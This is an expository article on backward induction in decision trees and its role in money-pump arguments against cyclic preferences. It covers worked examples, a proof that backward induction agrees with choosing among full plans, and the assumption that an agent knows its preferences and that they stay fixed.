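# Backward induction with known and stable preferences, and its role in money-pump arguments

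## Decision trees, preferences and the basic money pump

Backward induction is a method for making a series of choices. An agent starts with the last choice it could face, predicts what it would do there, and takes that prediction into account at the choice before, working back to the first. These predictions usually rest on the assumption that the agent knows its preferences and expects them to stay the same. Decision theorists rely on both the method and the assumption in money-pump arguments, which try to prove that a pattern of preferences is irrational by showing that an agent who has it would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free.

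### Trees, prospects and preferences

A decision tree is a diagram of a series of choices and chance events. It branches from a single starting point, and each path ends in a final outcome. At a choice node, the agent picks the branch; at a chance node, chance determines it. Decision theorists usually draw choice nodes as squares and chance nodes as circles. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a book-length defence of such arguments, defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. If an agent cares about how it got its coffee as well as about the coffee, the description must include both.

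Suppose an agent can either accept $2 or toss a coin. On tails it gets nothing, and on heads it may choose coffee or tea. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node that the agent can reach by following the plan. "Go for the toss, and take coffee on heads" is a plan. So is "take the $2", which needn't mention drinks because an agent who takes the money never gets to choose one. Each plan has a prospect, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. The first plan gives a one-half chance of coffee and a one-half chance of nothing. The second gives $2 for certain, which makes it a sure prospect, one with only one possible outcome.

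A preference is a comparison between prospects. On the rough definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, an agent who prefers coffee to tea considers coffee more desirable or more worthy of choice. Formal treatments build on a weaker relation, in which the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, if it ranks X at least as high as Y but not Y at least as high as X. It is indifferent between them if it ranks each at least as high as the other, and it has a preferential gap if it ranks neither at least as high as the other. "Prefers" on its own normally means strict preference.

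For Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, to prefer X to Y is to judge that only X would be worth choosing if the options were just X and Y. Such a preference does not by itself determine what to choose from three or more options.

Money pumps also rely heavily on sourings. A souring of a prospect A, written A−, is a prospect just like A but certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about. The standard example is A with a little less money, but for an agent who minds waiting, A with an extra minute in the queue would work equally well.

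### How preferences come to form a cycle

An agent has cyclic preferences if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gustafsson illustrates this with cups of coffee. Let A be a cup with one lump of sugar, B a cup with two, and C a cup with three. The drinker wants to limit their sugar intake, so they prefer less sugar when they can't taste the difference. They can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so A ≻ B and B ≻ C. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they have a sweet tooth, so C ≻ A.

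The cycle arises because differences too small to matter individually can matter a good deal when added together. At each step, the difference in taste is too small to matter, so sugar intake decides the preference. Over two steps, the difference in taste becomes noticeable and outweighs the difference in sugar. Rabinowicz finds the same structure when people cut across a lawn. Each extra crossing saves someone time and does no visible damage, so it always looks like an improvement. But after enough crossings the lawn is a mess, and the time saved does not make up for it.

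Cyclic preferences can also come from voting among criteria. Suppose an agent compares options on three criteria and prefers whichever option wins on most of them. The first criterion ranks A above B above C, the second B above C above A, and the third C above A above B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three criteria. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, with one agent's criteria in place of voters. Such cycles can occur even with large majorities. Rabinowicz describes a cycle of a hundred options ranked on a hundred criteria, in which ninety-nine criteria favour every step.

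*Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reexamines data from more than twenty studies of people and animals and concludes that there is no unambiguous evidence of such cyclic preferences. But the philosophical question does not depend on whether many people have them. The examples give an intelligible reason for each preference in the cycle, so anyone who holds that the cycle is irrational needs an argument.

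### Three trades around the cycle

The standard money pump is the best-known argument of this sort. The agent has the cyclic preferences above and starts with A. An exploiter makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the agent turns one down.

| Offer | The agent holds | The exploiter offers | Relevant preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | C ≻ A |
| 2 | C | B | B ≻ C |
| 3 | B | A− | A− ≻ B |

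An agent who accepts all three ends up with A−. It could have had A by refusing the first offer and walking away.

The third row requires the agent to prefer the soured A− to B, which does not follow from the cycle alone. Gustafsson argues that if an agent strictly prefers A to B, then there is some loss, perhaps a minute one, that it would accept to have A instead of B. Without this principle, an agent could escape every money pump by refusing to pay anything for what it prefers. The principle looks less secure for an agent who cares only about things that come in indivisible units, such as whole cents, because even one cent might be too much. For such cases, Gustafsson replaces the sure loss with a small chance of a loss. The exploiter then gains only with some probability but still risks nothing.

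Whether the agent accepts all three offers depends on how it deliberates. A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make. It prefers C to A, so it accepts the first offer and trades A for C. It prefers B to C, so it accepts the second. It prefers A− to B, so it accepts the third and pays. The agent never compares A− with A, which would show that it has lost out, because no offer is a choice between the two.

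In other versions, the agent pays for every trade. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a stamp collector with cyclic preferences pays ten cents per swap. After three swaps she has her first stamp back and is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. This version assumes that each preferred swap is worth some payment, however much the collector has already paid. In Gustafsson's version, the agent goes through the cycle once and pays only at the last step, so the argument need only assume that the difference between A and B is worth paying for. This weaker assumption is enough because the argument requires only that the agent pays some amount, however small.

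### From exploitation to irrationality

Being exploited in one contrived situation does not yet show that an agent's preferences are irrational. Rabinowicz separates two claims that people tend to conflate: that an agent with cyclic preferences is open to exploitation, and that this openness shows the preferences to be irrational. Someone can accept the first claim without the second, which Rabinowicz himself doubts. He argues that cyclic preferences might be well grounded in the many respects in which options differ, and that an attitude's rationality depends on its grounds as well as its consequences.

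Gustafsson closes the gap with two principles. The Principle of Unexploitability applies when an agent knows what choices lie ahead and can follow either of two plans. Under the first plan, it turns down all of the exploiter's offers and keeps X. Under the second, it ends up with X−, a souring that it likes less than X. The principle holds that a rational agent does not follow the second plan. The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability holds that if a combination of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then that combination is irrational in every situation.

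A money-pump argument therefore has a fixed form. It starts with an alleged requirement on preferences, such as that they not be cyclic, and an imagined agent who violates it but is otherwise rational. In some possible series of offers, which the agent knows in advance, it pays for what it could have kept for free. If the two principles hold, the violation is irrational.

The money-pump argument depends heavily on Preferential Invulnerability. Few people will ever meet an exploiter with the right three offers, so a critic may wonder why such a remote possibility should count against preferences that do no harm in ordinary life. Gustafsson replies that there is no rational luck, meaning that whether an agent is rational should not depend on the situation it happens to be in. On this view, money pumps test how preferences fit together, without predicting bad results. A reader who thinks rationality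 means doing well in the circumstances one is likely to face will find the principle too strong.

### The wider aim: expected utility theory

Cyclic preferences are the most discussed target of money-pump arguments, but Gustafsson uses these arguments to defend expected utility theory, a whole theory of rational preference. It holds that a rational agent's preferences fit some assignment of numbers, called utilities, to final outcomes. The expected utility of a prospect is the sum Σ p(o) · u(o), where o runs over the final outcomes, p(o) is the probability of o in that prospect and u(o) is its utility. The agent ranks prospect X at least as high as prospect Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as great as Y's. If coffee has utility 10 and getting nothing has utility 0, a one-half chance of coffee and otherwise nothing has expected utility 5, so the agent prefers a sure outcome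 with utility 6 to that chance.

For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, the theory follows from four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent ranks at least one of them at least as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
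- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

The coffee drinker prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which violates transitivity. Transitivity requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to rank A at least as high as C. Gustafsson holds that money-pump arguments succeed for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he offers only an argument that comes close to being a money-pump argument.

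### Origins, and the objection from foresight

The first money-pump story appeared in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes 1955). A department head offers Mr. S. a choice of three posts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by only $500, but he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays $1,000 more. The department head lets him trade up from assistant to associate professor for a small bribe, and then to full professor for another $25. He then remembers that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor, and offers to arrange that too. A footnote credits Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with inspiring the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the underlying idea to Frank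 Ramsey, who observed in the 1920s that a person whose attitudes violate certain axioms of probability and preference would buy a bet that loses whatever happens. Gustafsson finds the first use of the term "money pump" in *Emerging technologies for making decisions* (Edwards, Lindman and Phillips 1965).

Before telling the story, Davidson and colleagues give a different argument. They propose that a rational choice selects an option to which the agent prefers no other. Mr. S. has no such option, because whichever post he picks, he prefers another. Gustafsson suggests that the bribes may have been meant only to dramatise the point that Mr. S. would regret any choice from the three. Rabinowicz questions the proposed rule for choosing from larger sets, since an option might be worth choosing from among three even if the agent would choose one of the others over it when offered only those two.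 This objection does not help Mr. S. against the department head, who only ever offers him a choice between two posts.

The department head also has an advantage because Mr. S. learns of each offer only when it comes. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick based an objection on this. He argued that a person who sees where the offers are leading "need not act as if he wore blinders" (quoted by Rabinowicz) and may well turn one down, which would stop the pump.

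Rabinowicz explains that the objection is serious because people who lack information often act to their own disadvantage, and nobody calls them irrational for it. Losing to a better-informed opponent does not show that one's preferences are defective. A money-pump argument must show that the preferences work against the agent given what the agent itself knows, so the agent must know at least as much as the exploiter, including what the exploiter plans to offer. The myopic agent's loss does not show this. If the agent does not know that further offers are coming, ignorance explains the loss. If it knows about them but ignores them, it is short-sighted as well as having cyclic preferences, and the short-sightedness may be causing the loss. An agent with the same cyclic preferences who knows all three offers in advance and reasons backward from the last one will trade A for C, decline the next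 offer and pay nothing.

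## Reasoning backward through a tree, step by step

Backward induction, which decision theorists also call sophisticated choice, starts from the last choice in a tree. It therefore applies directly only to trees that end after finitely many steps.

### The algorithm

An expected-utility maximizer can carry out the procedure with numbers. It assigns a value V to every point in the tree, starting from the ends:

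- At a final outcome o, V = u(o), the utility of that outcome.
- At a choice node, V is the highest V among the points that directly follow.
- At a chance node, V = Σ pᵢ · Vᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of branch i and Vᵢ is the value of the point it leads to.

At each choice node the agent also marks the branch with the highest V. Its plan is to follow the marked branches from the start.

An agent with cyclic preferences has no utility function, so it cannot compute these values. It can still reason backward by passing back prospects instead of numbers. A final outcome counts as the sure prospect of that outcome. At a choice node, the agent uses its predictions about later nodes to work out which prospect each branch leads to, then passes back the one it would choose. At a chance node, it combines the branches' prospects according to their probabilities. Apart from the tree, the agent needs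 to know only which prospect it would choose at each choice node.

Both forms treat a late node as if the rest of the tree did not exist. They rely on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what is rational at a node depends only on the options the agent can still reach from it.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent owns a plot of land that may hold oil. It can sell the plot now for $40, or pay $5 for a survey, which has a 0.6 probability of a good result. After a good survey, drilling brings in $100 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, which is $80 on average. The agent could instead sell the plot for $45. After a bad survey, the probability of oil is 0.1, so drilling brings in $10 on average, and the agent could instead sell the plot for $20. The agent cares only about money and values every dollar equally, so its utilities are dollar amounts.

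The agent starts with the two choices after the survey. It would drill after a good result, since 80 is more than 45, and sell after a bad one, since 20 is more than 10. The survey therefore has an expected value of 0.6 · 80 + 0.4 · 20 = 56, or 51 after the fee. At the first node, the agent compares 51 with 40 and pays for the survey.

The steps are the same if the agent uses prospects instead of numbers. Drilling after a good survey gives a 0.8 chance of ending up with $95 and a 0.2 chance of losing the $5 fee. Selling after a bad survey gives $15 for certain. The survey therefore gives a 0.48 chance of $95, a 0.12 chance of losing $5 and a 0.4 chance of $15. The agent then compares this prospect with $40 for certain. Its expected value is again $51, but an agent that does not maximize expected value could compare them in some other way.

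The agent could also have listed all its plans at the start and picked the best.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take $40 now | 40 | $40 |
| Survey, then drill whatever the result | 0.6 · 80 + 0.4 · 10 − 5 | $47 |
| Survey, then drill if good and sell if bad | 0.6 · 80 + 0.4 · 20 − 5 | $51 |
| Survey, then sell if good and drill if bad | 0.6 · 45 + 0.4 · 10 − 5 | $26 |
| Survey, then sell whatever the result | 0.6 · 45 + 0.4 · 20 − 5 | $30 |

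The best plan on the list is the one the agent found by working backward, and it has the same value. The list is short here, but if the survey had ten possible results with two options after each, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans would begin with the survey. Working backward would take ten comparisons after the survey and one more at the start.

An agent may run out of time before completing a backward induction. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) gives an example in which a player chooses between a safe move worth 0 and a risky move to which the opponent has many possible replies. All of the replies except the last favour the player. Backward induction prescribes the safe move, because the opponent would pick that last reply. But a player who checks the replies in order and runs out of time before the last one will have found nothing wrong with the risky move. The move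 that backward induction prescribes can therefore differ from the one an agent is able to work out. The standard money pump has only three choice nodes, so lack of time cannot explain why an agent falls victim to it.

### From Cayley's lottery to game theory

In 1875, the English mathematician Arthur Cayley published a lottery puzzle in *Problems and Solutions*. A person draws a ticket, looks at it, and either keeps it or draws again from the remaining tickets, up to a fixed number of draws. The person receives the value of the last ticket drawn. Cayley asked how much the lottery is worth to someone who plays optimally.

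At every choice, Cayley's solution is to compare the ticket in hand with the average value of drawing again and take the greater. Suppose there are four tickets, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 pounds, and the person may draw at most twice. Someone who draws the 1 should draw again, because the other three tickets average 3, and so should someone who draws the 2, because the others average 8/3. The person should keep a 3 or a 4. The four cases are equally likely, so the lottery is worth (3 + 8/3 + 3 + 4)/4, or about £3.17. Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, identifies this as the method now known as backward induction. He reports Cayley's values for the same four tickets: £2.50 with one draw, about £3.54 with three, and £4 with four, since a person with four draws can wait for the best ticket.

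Game theorists often trace the method to a 1913 paper on chess by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo. In *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, Schwalbe and Walker (1997) report that the paper contains no backward induction. Zermelo had no stopping rule for chess, so a game could go on forever and have no last move to reason from. He mainly asked how quickly a player in a winning position can force the win. He argued that it never takes more moves than there are positions, because otherwise some position would occur twice, and the player could have made the later, winning move the first time. According to Schwalbe and Walker, the first proof by backward induction seems to be in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory, and Harold Kuhn was the first to connect Zermelo with induction, in 1953. Their history covers games between opponents, so it leaves out Cayley's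 single-player lottery.

### Why the two methods agree

The agreement in the survey example holds for any finite tree T and any agent with one fixed utility function. Let M(T) be the highest expected utility of any plan for T, and let V(T) be the value that the agent finds at the start by reasoning backward. Then V(T) = M(T). The proof is by induction on the size of the tree.

If T is the smallest kind of tree, just a final outcome o, there is nothing to choose. The only plan has expected utility u(o), and V(T) is also u(o).

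*Larger trees.* Suppose the first node of T leads to smaller trees T₁, …, Tₙ, and that V(Tᵢ) = M(Tᵢ) for each. There are two cases.

If the first node is a choice node, a plan for T consists of a branch i and a plan for Tᵢ. The plan has the same expected utility in T as in Tᵢ, because taking the branch leaves its prospect unchanged. The best plan for T is therefore the best of the best plans for the smaller trees:

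M(T) = max M(Tᵢ) = max V(Tᵢ) = V(T).

If the first node is a chance node, a plan for T consists of a plan sᵢ for every Tᵢ, since chance might lead to any of them. The expected utility of the whole is Σ pᵢ · EU(sᵢ), where EU(sᵢ) is the expected utility of sᵢ in Tᵢ. The agent can pick each sᵢ without affecting the others, and no probability is negative, so the sum is highest when each sᵢ is a best plan for its own tree:

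M(T) = Σ pᵢ · M(Tᵢ) = Σ pᵢ · V(Tᵢ) = V(T).

Every finite tree grows out of final outcomes in this way, so the result holds for all of them.

In both cases, the assumption of fixed preferences is needed at the step from M(Tᵢ) to V(Tᵢ). M(Tᵢ) is the most the agent could get in Tᵢ, judged by its utilities at the start, while V(Tᵢ) depends on what the agent will actually do there. The two are equal only if the later choices follow the same utilities. Suppose the landowner knows that after a good survey it will become afraid of drilling and sell. The available plans do not change, and "drill if good, sell if bad" still has the highest value, at $51. But working backward, the landowner now predicts a sale either way, which makes the survey worth 0.6 · 45 + 0.4 · 20 − 5 = $30, so it takes the $40 instead.

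Independence matters only at chance nodes. Expected utility is a sum with a separate term for each branch, so the best choice after a good survey doesn't depend on what the agent would do after a bad one. Without independence, an agent might prefer drilling to selling after a good result, yet at the start prefer a plan to sell after that result.

### Other ways of choosing

Many decision theorists reject expected utility theory, or think that agents often lack the precise probabilities it requires. For them, whether working backward and listing plans give the same result is an open question. Huntley (2011), in *Sequential Decision Making For Choice Functions On Gambles*, points out a preliminary difficulty. The standard way of working backward replaces each solved choice node with a single value, which is impossible if the agent's way of choosing leaves several options that are not equivalent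 to one another.

Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, get around the difficulty by passing back every plan that the agent has not yet rejected. They represent the agent's way of choosing with a choice function, which selects the acceptable options, always at least one, from any finite set, given what the agent has learned so far. The function need not involve utilities, probabilities or even a ranking. They prove that working backward gives the same result in every tree as choosing from a list of all the plans exactly when the choice function meets four conditions.

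Two of the conditions concern changes in the set of options. Removing rejected options must not affect which of the others are acceptable, and an option that is acceptable in a large set must remain acceptable in any smaller set that contains it. Another condition, which is one half of independence, is that a continuation that is unacceptable by itself must not become acceptable because of what the agent would have gotten if chance had gone the other way. The last condition is roughly that if two options have the same results in every case that is still possible, the agent may not accept one and reject the other.

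The agent doesn't need to be able to rank all its options to reason this way. Suppose it rejects an option only if another is better however a coin lands. It can choose X, which pays $3 on heads and $1 on tails, or Y, which pays nothing on heads and $5 on tails. Neither is better both ways, so both are acceptable. Now add an earlier choice between taking Z, which pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and going on to choose between X and Y. Z is better than X both ways, so only Y and Z are acceptable in the whole tree. An agent who works backward keeps both X and Y at the later choice, then compares them with Z and drops X, which also leaves Y and Z.

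The example also shows that agreement can hold without a stricter requirement, which Huntley and Troffaes call subtree perfectness. This requires that the solution of the whole tree, restricted to any part the agent may still reach, be exactly the solution of that part taken separately. It fails here because X is acceptable at the later node considered alone but not as part of the whole tree. Huntley and Troffaes prove that subtree perfectness demands much more than agreement does, because the agent must rank all its options, ties allowed, and satisfy a full version of independence. They also show that two well-known rules for agents with a range of probability distributions still allow working back, though neither produces a complete ranking. The first, E-admissibility, accepts an option if it has the highest expected utility on at least one distribution in the range. The second, maximality,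 rejects an option only if some single alternative does better on all of them.

The agent needs to pass back *all* the acceptable options. Suppose we replace Z with W, which pays $2 on heads and nothing on tails. X is better than W whether the coin lands heads or tails, but Y is not. If the agent settles on Y at the later node and passes back only that, W looks acceptable at the first node, and the agent may take it even though it could have planned for X. Le Roux (2007), in *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria*, studies a version of backward induction that selects one option at each node, in games with any number of players and arbitrary preferences. He finds that this method is certain to produce an equilibrium in every part of the game only if each player can rank all the outcomes.

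An agent that works backward through a tree might be searching for a good plan, in which case it should keep considering every acceptable continuation. Or it might be predicting its own behaviour, in which case a continuation that it will not choose is no use to it, however good. Huntley and Troffaes are concerned with searching for a plan, and they say it remains unclear whether backward induction has any justification beyond practicality. In money-pump arguments, the agent is predicting. It works backward because it will face the later choices when it reaches them and can't assume that it will then do whatever looks best now.

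### The standard money pump, solved backward

The coffee drinker in the standard money pump again starts with A, but now knows all three offers in advance. They reason backward from the last offer, filling in the table below from the top.

| Offer | Accepting leads to | Declining leads to | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: A− for B | A− | B | Accept, since A− ≻ B |
| 2: B for C | A− | C | Decline, since C ≻ A− |
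| 1: C for A | C | A | Accept, since C ≻ A |

The agent trades once, keeps C, and pays nothing. The exploiter has swapped one cup of coffee for another and made no profit.

The second step is decisive. The agent prefers B to C, but it declines the exploiter's offer of B because it knows it would then trade B for A−. It is effectively choosing between A− and C, and it prefers C. A myopic agent compares only B with C, so it accepts B, then trades it for A− and ends up with a loss.

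The second step also requires the agent to prefer C to A−, which does not follow from the cycle alone. Gustafsson finds this preference plausible because the agent already prefers C to A, and A− is only a worse version of A. In the coffee example, someone who would rather have three lumps of sugar than one is very unlikely to change their mind because the cup with one lump has become more expensive.

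The result also holds when the exploiter charges for every trade instead of only the last. In *Risk*, a textbook chapter on decision theory, an agent with the same cycle starts with C and can pay a penny for each of three swaps, first to B, then to A, then back to C. An agent that reasons backward predicts that it would make the third swap. At the second offer, it is choosing between B for a penny in total and C for three pennies, so it keeps B. At the first offer, it is choosing between B for a penny and C for free, so it pays the penny. The penny buys something it prefers to what it had, and the tree contains no cheaper way to get B. As the chapter makes explicit, the agent must know the whole series of offers and its own preferences, so that it can work out what it would do at every later point.

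### Naive choice

To protect itself, the agent must foresee its own choices as well as the offers. A naive chooser knows the whole tree, but it starts on the available plan with the best prospect without asking whether it will follow through.

In the standard pump there are four plans. Declining at once gives A, accepting once and then declining gives C, accepting twice and then declining gives B, and accepting all three offers gives A−. The naive chooser must pick one of these plans, but its preferences over their outcomes are cyclic, since it prefers C to A, A to A−, A− to B, and B to C. The usual rule for choosing from a set, which Gustafsson calls the Maximization Rule, permits an option only if the agent prefers no other available option to it, so it permits none of the four.

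An agent in this position needs a further rule. Gustafsson uses the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which he takes from the political scientist Thomas Schwartz. An option Y covers an option X if the agent prefers Y to X and to everything in the set to which it prefers X. The rule permits exactly the options that nothing covers. Here A covers A−, because the agent prefers A both to A− and to B, the only option to which it prefers A−. Nothing covers A. The agent prefers C to A, but it prefers A to B and does not prefer C to B. Nothing covers B or C either, for similar reasons. So the rule permits A, B and C and forbids A−, as it should, since nobody has a reason to choose A− when A is available.

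Another rule from Schwartz gives a worse result. It looks for the smallest groups of options such that the agent prefers nothing outside the group to anything inside it, and it permits every option in such a group. The four options form a single cycle of preferences, so any smaller group leaves out an option that the agent prefers to one inside it. The rule therefore permits all four options, including A−, and an agent who followed it could lose money in a single choice, even without an exploiter.

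A naive chooser using the Uncovered-Choice Rule may aim for B, so it accepts the first offer. At the second offer, it can still reach C, B or A−. Its preferences among these form a cycle, so B is still permitted and it accepts again. At the third offer, only B and A− remain. A would have ruled out A−, but it is no longer available, so the agent chooses A−, which it prefers to B, and pays.

The naive chooser could have avoided this loss by aiming for A and declining the first offer, or by stopping at C. But its way of choosing permits the loss, and it can reach A− without ever adopting a plan that leads there. The loss comes from its plan to end up with B, which it was never going to complete. An agent that works backward discards that plan at the first step of its reasoning.

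Huntley and Troffaes's conditions show where the two methods give different results. They require an option that is acceptable in a large set to remain acceptable in any smaller set that contains it. B fails this requirement because it is acceptable among all four options, but not when the only alternative is A−. Listing the plans therefore leaves A, B and C, while working back leaves only C.

### Where the procedure stalls

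Backward induction needed no special rule for cycles in the standard pump, because the agent faced only two options at a time. If the agent must choose between A, B and C at a single node, it has the same problem as the naive chooser. Whichever option it might predict it will choose, it prefers another.

Only cyclic preferences cause this difficulty. Le Roux proves that if no player's preferences contain a cycle, every finite game in which players move in turn has an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies that no player would want to depart from alone. He also proves that if some player's preferences do contain a cycle, there is a game without an equilibrium. He had a computer check the proof. For a single agent facing choices without chance events, an equilibrium is a plan to which the agent prefers no other. So an agent without cyclic preferences has such a plan in every finite tree,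 but an agent with cyclic preferences lacks one in some trees.

The agent's choice at the three-way node depends on whether its preference cycle is vicious or benign. Rabinowicz calls a cycle vicious if no rational choice from the whole cycle is possible, and benign if some of the options are still worthy of choice. If the cycle is vicious, the agent has no rational choice to predict, so it can't use backward induction to settle any earlier choice that depends on this one. If the cycle is benign, more than one choice may be rational, and the agent may not be able to predict which it would make. For example, the Uncovered-Choice Rule permits all three of A, B and C. Suppose the agent can take A− before reaching the three-way node. It should continue to the node if it would choose A or C there, since it prefers either to A−, but it should take A− if it would choose B. Its preferences between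 pairs of options don't determine which of the three it would choose.

An ordinary tie is harmless by comparison. If an expected-utility maximizer is indifferent between two options at a later node, they have the same utility, and the agent can pass that number back without knowing which option it would take. Ties cause trouble in games because a choice that makes no difference to one player can matter a great deal to another. Le Roux describes a player who chooses between left and right, after which a second player picks the final outcome. The first player receives 0 or 5 after going left, and 1, 2 or 3 after going right. The second player gets nothing from any outcome, so has no reason to pick one over another. The first player cannot tell whether the second will toss a coin or "phone a friend", and has no probabilities for the outcomes.

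In such cases, a player might judge each move by the worst that could follow, which favours going right in Le Roux's example, or by the best, which favours going left. Seven develops cautious rules for games in which later ties leave it open how play will continue. For a single agent, Huntley and Troffaes describe the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld's idea of treating a later node with several acceptable options as a chance node with probabilities entirely unknown to the agent. Each proposal adds something to the agent's preferences, and an agent who rejected the addition could also reject the resulting prediction. An argument meant to rely on preferences alone is therefore better without such nodes. The standard money pump has none, because the agent has only two options at each node and strictly prefers the prospect of one to that of the other.

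## The assumption that preferences are known and stay fixed

When the coffee drinker predicts that they would trade B for A− at the last offer, they rely on the list of offers, but they also assume that they know what they prefer and that they will still prefer it two offers later. Writers on money pumps usually state these assumptions in a sentence without discussing them further. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, say that the agent's preferences are "assumed to be stable", so that an agent who has traded A for C still prefers B to C. Gustafsson says in his later book that they are "held constant throughout".

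### Three parts of the assumption

Both statements describe the agent's preferences. Backward induction also depends on what the agent believes about them, so the full stability assumption has three parts:

- Constancy: the agent has the same ranking at every choice node, including nodes it never reaches.
- Self-knowledge: the agent knows what its ranking is now.
- Expected constancy: at every node, the agent expects to have the same ranking at all later nodes.

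An agent can satisfy any one of these conditions without the others. Someone may have had the same tastes for years and still misjudge them, or may know their current tastes and wrongly expect them to last.

Knowing the decision tree doesn't mean knowing one's future preferences. For example, a diner can know every dish on the menu but not whether they will want dessert after the main course.

Knowing one's preferences and keeping them fixed does not guarantee acting on them. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty defends a pump of a different design and makes two separate assumptions: that the agent's choices do not change its later preferences, and that it makes each choice solely on the basis of its preferences. The first is weaker than constancy, because preferences can change for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices, such as tiredness. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that even both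 assumptions together determine what the agent will do. An earlier choice might damage the agent's rationality, so that it perversely turns down an offer just because it prefers to accept, even if its preferences are constant and it knows them. Backward induction therefore also requires the agent to have some trust in its later rationality.

Finally, constant preferences do not guarantee Decision-Tree Separability. Suppose an agent holding B prefers A− to B but refuses the trade because it gave up A earlier and will not pay to get it back. Its ranking of A− and B has not changed, but its choice depends on an option it can no longer reach, which separability forbids.

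### The standard pump, line by line

The drinker does all the reasoning in this table before answering the first offer.

| Conclusion | Preference used | What the drinker relies on |
|---|---|---|
| At offer 3, I would accept A− for B | A− ≻ B | Knowing this preference now, and expecting to have it at offer 3 |
| At offer 2, I would decline B for C | C ≻ A− | Knowing this preference now, expecting to have it at offer 2, and expecting to predict offer 3 correctly when I get there |
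| At offer 1, I accept C for A | C ≻ A | Knowing this preference now, and the two predictions above |

The drinker now prefers A− to B, but they can use this to predict their choice at offer 3 only if they expect to have the same preference when they hold B.

Predicting the choice at offer 2 requires more assumptions. The drinker must expect that, at that point, they will prefer C to A− and will still foresee taking A− at offer 3. Without the second expectation, they might predict that they would accept B in the mistaken hope of keeping it. So the drinker needs an expectation about their own later expectations, and a longer series of offers would require more layers of such expectations.

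Once the drinker has made the two predictions, their present preference for C over A determines their choice at offer 1. They need no further prediction because they are making that choice now.

Constancy does not appear in the table because the drinker reasons from beliefs, and constancy concerns whether those beliefs are true. It has to cover nodes that the agent never reaches. The drinker never faces offer 3 because they decline at offer 2, but they decline because of what they expect to do at offer 3. If constancy covered only the choices the drinker faces, they might have preferred B to A− at offer 3, in which case they would have given up B to avoid a trade they would never have made.

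### When expectation and preference come apart

Suppose first that the drinker's ranking stays fixed but they do not expect it to. They accept C at the first offer, planning to stop there. At the second offer, they become convinced that they will soon stop worrying about sugar. Without that worry, they would not pay for one lump instead of two, because the two cups taste the same to them. They therefore expect to keep B if they take it. They still worry about sugar for now, so they prefer B to C and accept B. At the third offer, they are as worried about sugar as ever, so they pay for A−.

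The drinker reasoned backward correctly at each offer and kept the same ranking throughout, but a false forecast was enough to make them pay for the cup they started with.

The timing of the mistake also matters. If the drinker had made the same false forecast before the first offer, they would have predicted ending up with B, which they like less than A, so they would have declined that offer and kept A. They would have lost no money, but they would have missed C, which they prefer to A and could have had for free.

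Now suppose that the agent expects its ranking to last, but it changes. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, describes a renter choosing among three flats at the same rent:

| Flat | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden flat | 40 m² | A garden | 5 minutes |
| Lake flat | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| Wall flat | 100 m² | A brick wall | 30 minutes |

At first the renter ranks the wall flat above the lake flat and the lake flat above the garden flat, as someone who cares mostly about space might. The renter chooses the lake flat over the garden flat, then switches to the wall flat. By the time the agency offers the garden flat again for a small fee, the renter ranks it first, as someone who cares mostly about the commute might, and pays the fee.

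Neither ranking contains a cycle. Backward induction would not have helped, because a renter who expected the original ranking to last would have predicted turning down the final offer. An agent can therefore pay for something it could have kept for free, even if its preferences at each moment are consistent.

### What it is to know one's preferences

What it means for an agent to know its own preferences depends on whether a preference is a state of mind or a pattern of choice. Rabinowicz takes the first view, treating preferences as judgements about what is worth choosing. An agent might know these judgements without knowing how it will behave. Rabinowicz warns that people do not always act on their preferences. To infer "I would take A−" from "I would prefer A− to B", the agent must also assume that it will act on what it prefers.

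Many economists instead identify preferences with choices, actual or hypothetical. Thoma, who works out what this would mean for money pumps, proposes that to prefer X to Y is to be disposed to choose X when X and Y are the only options. The restriction to two options is essential because, if a preference were a disposition to choose X over Y whatever else was available, nobody could have cyclic preferences. Any choice from A, B and C together would go against one of the preferences in the cycle, so the definition alone would rule out the agents that money-pump arguments are about.

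On the two-option definition, knowing one's preferences means being able to predict one's own choices between pairs. Expecting to prefer A− to B at the last offer therefore means expecting to take A−, and no further assumption is needed to get from the preference to the choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's perverse agent could not exist, because refusing A− would show that it preferred B.

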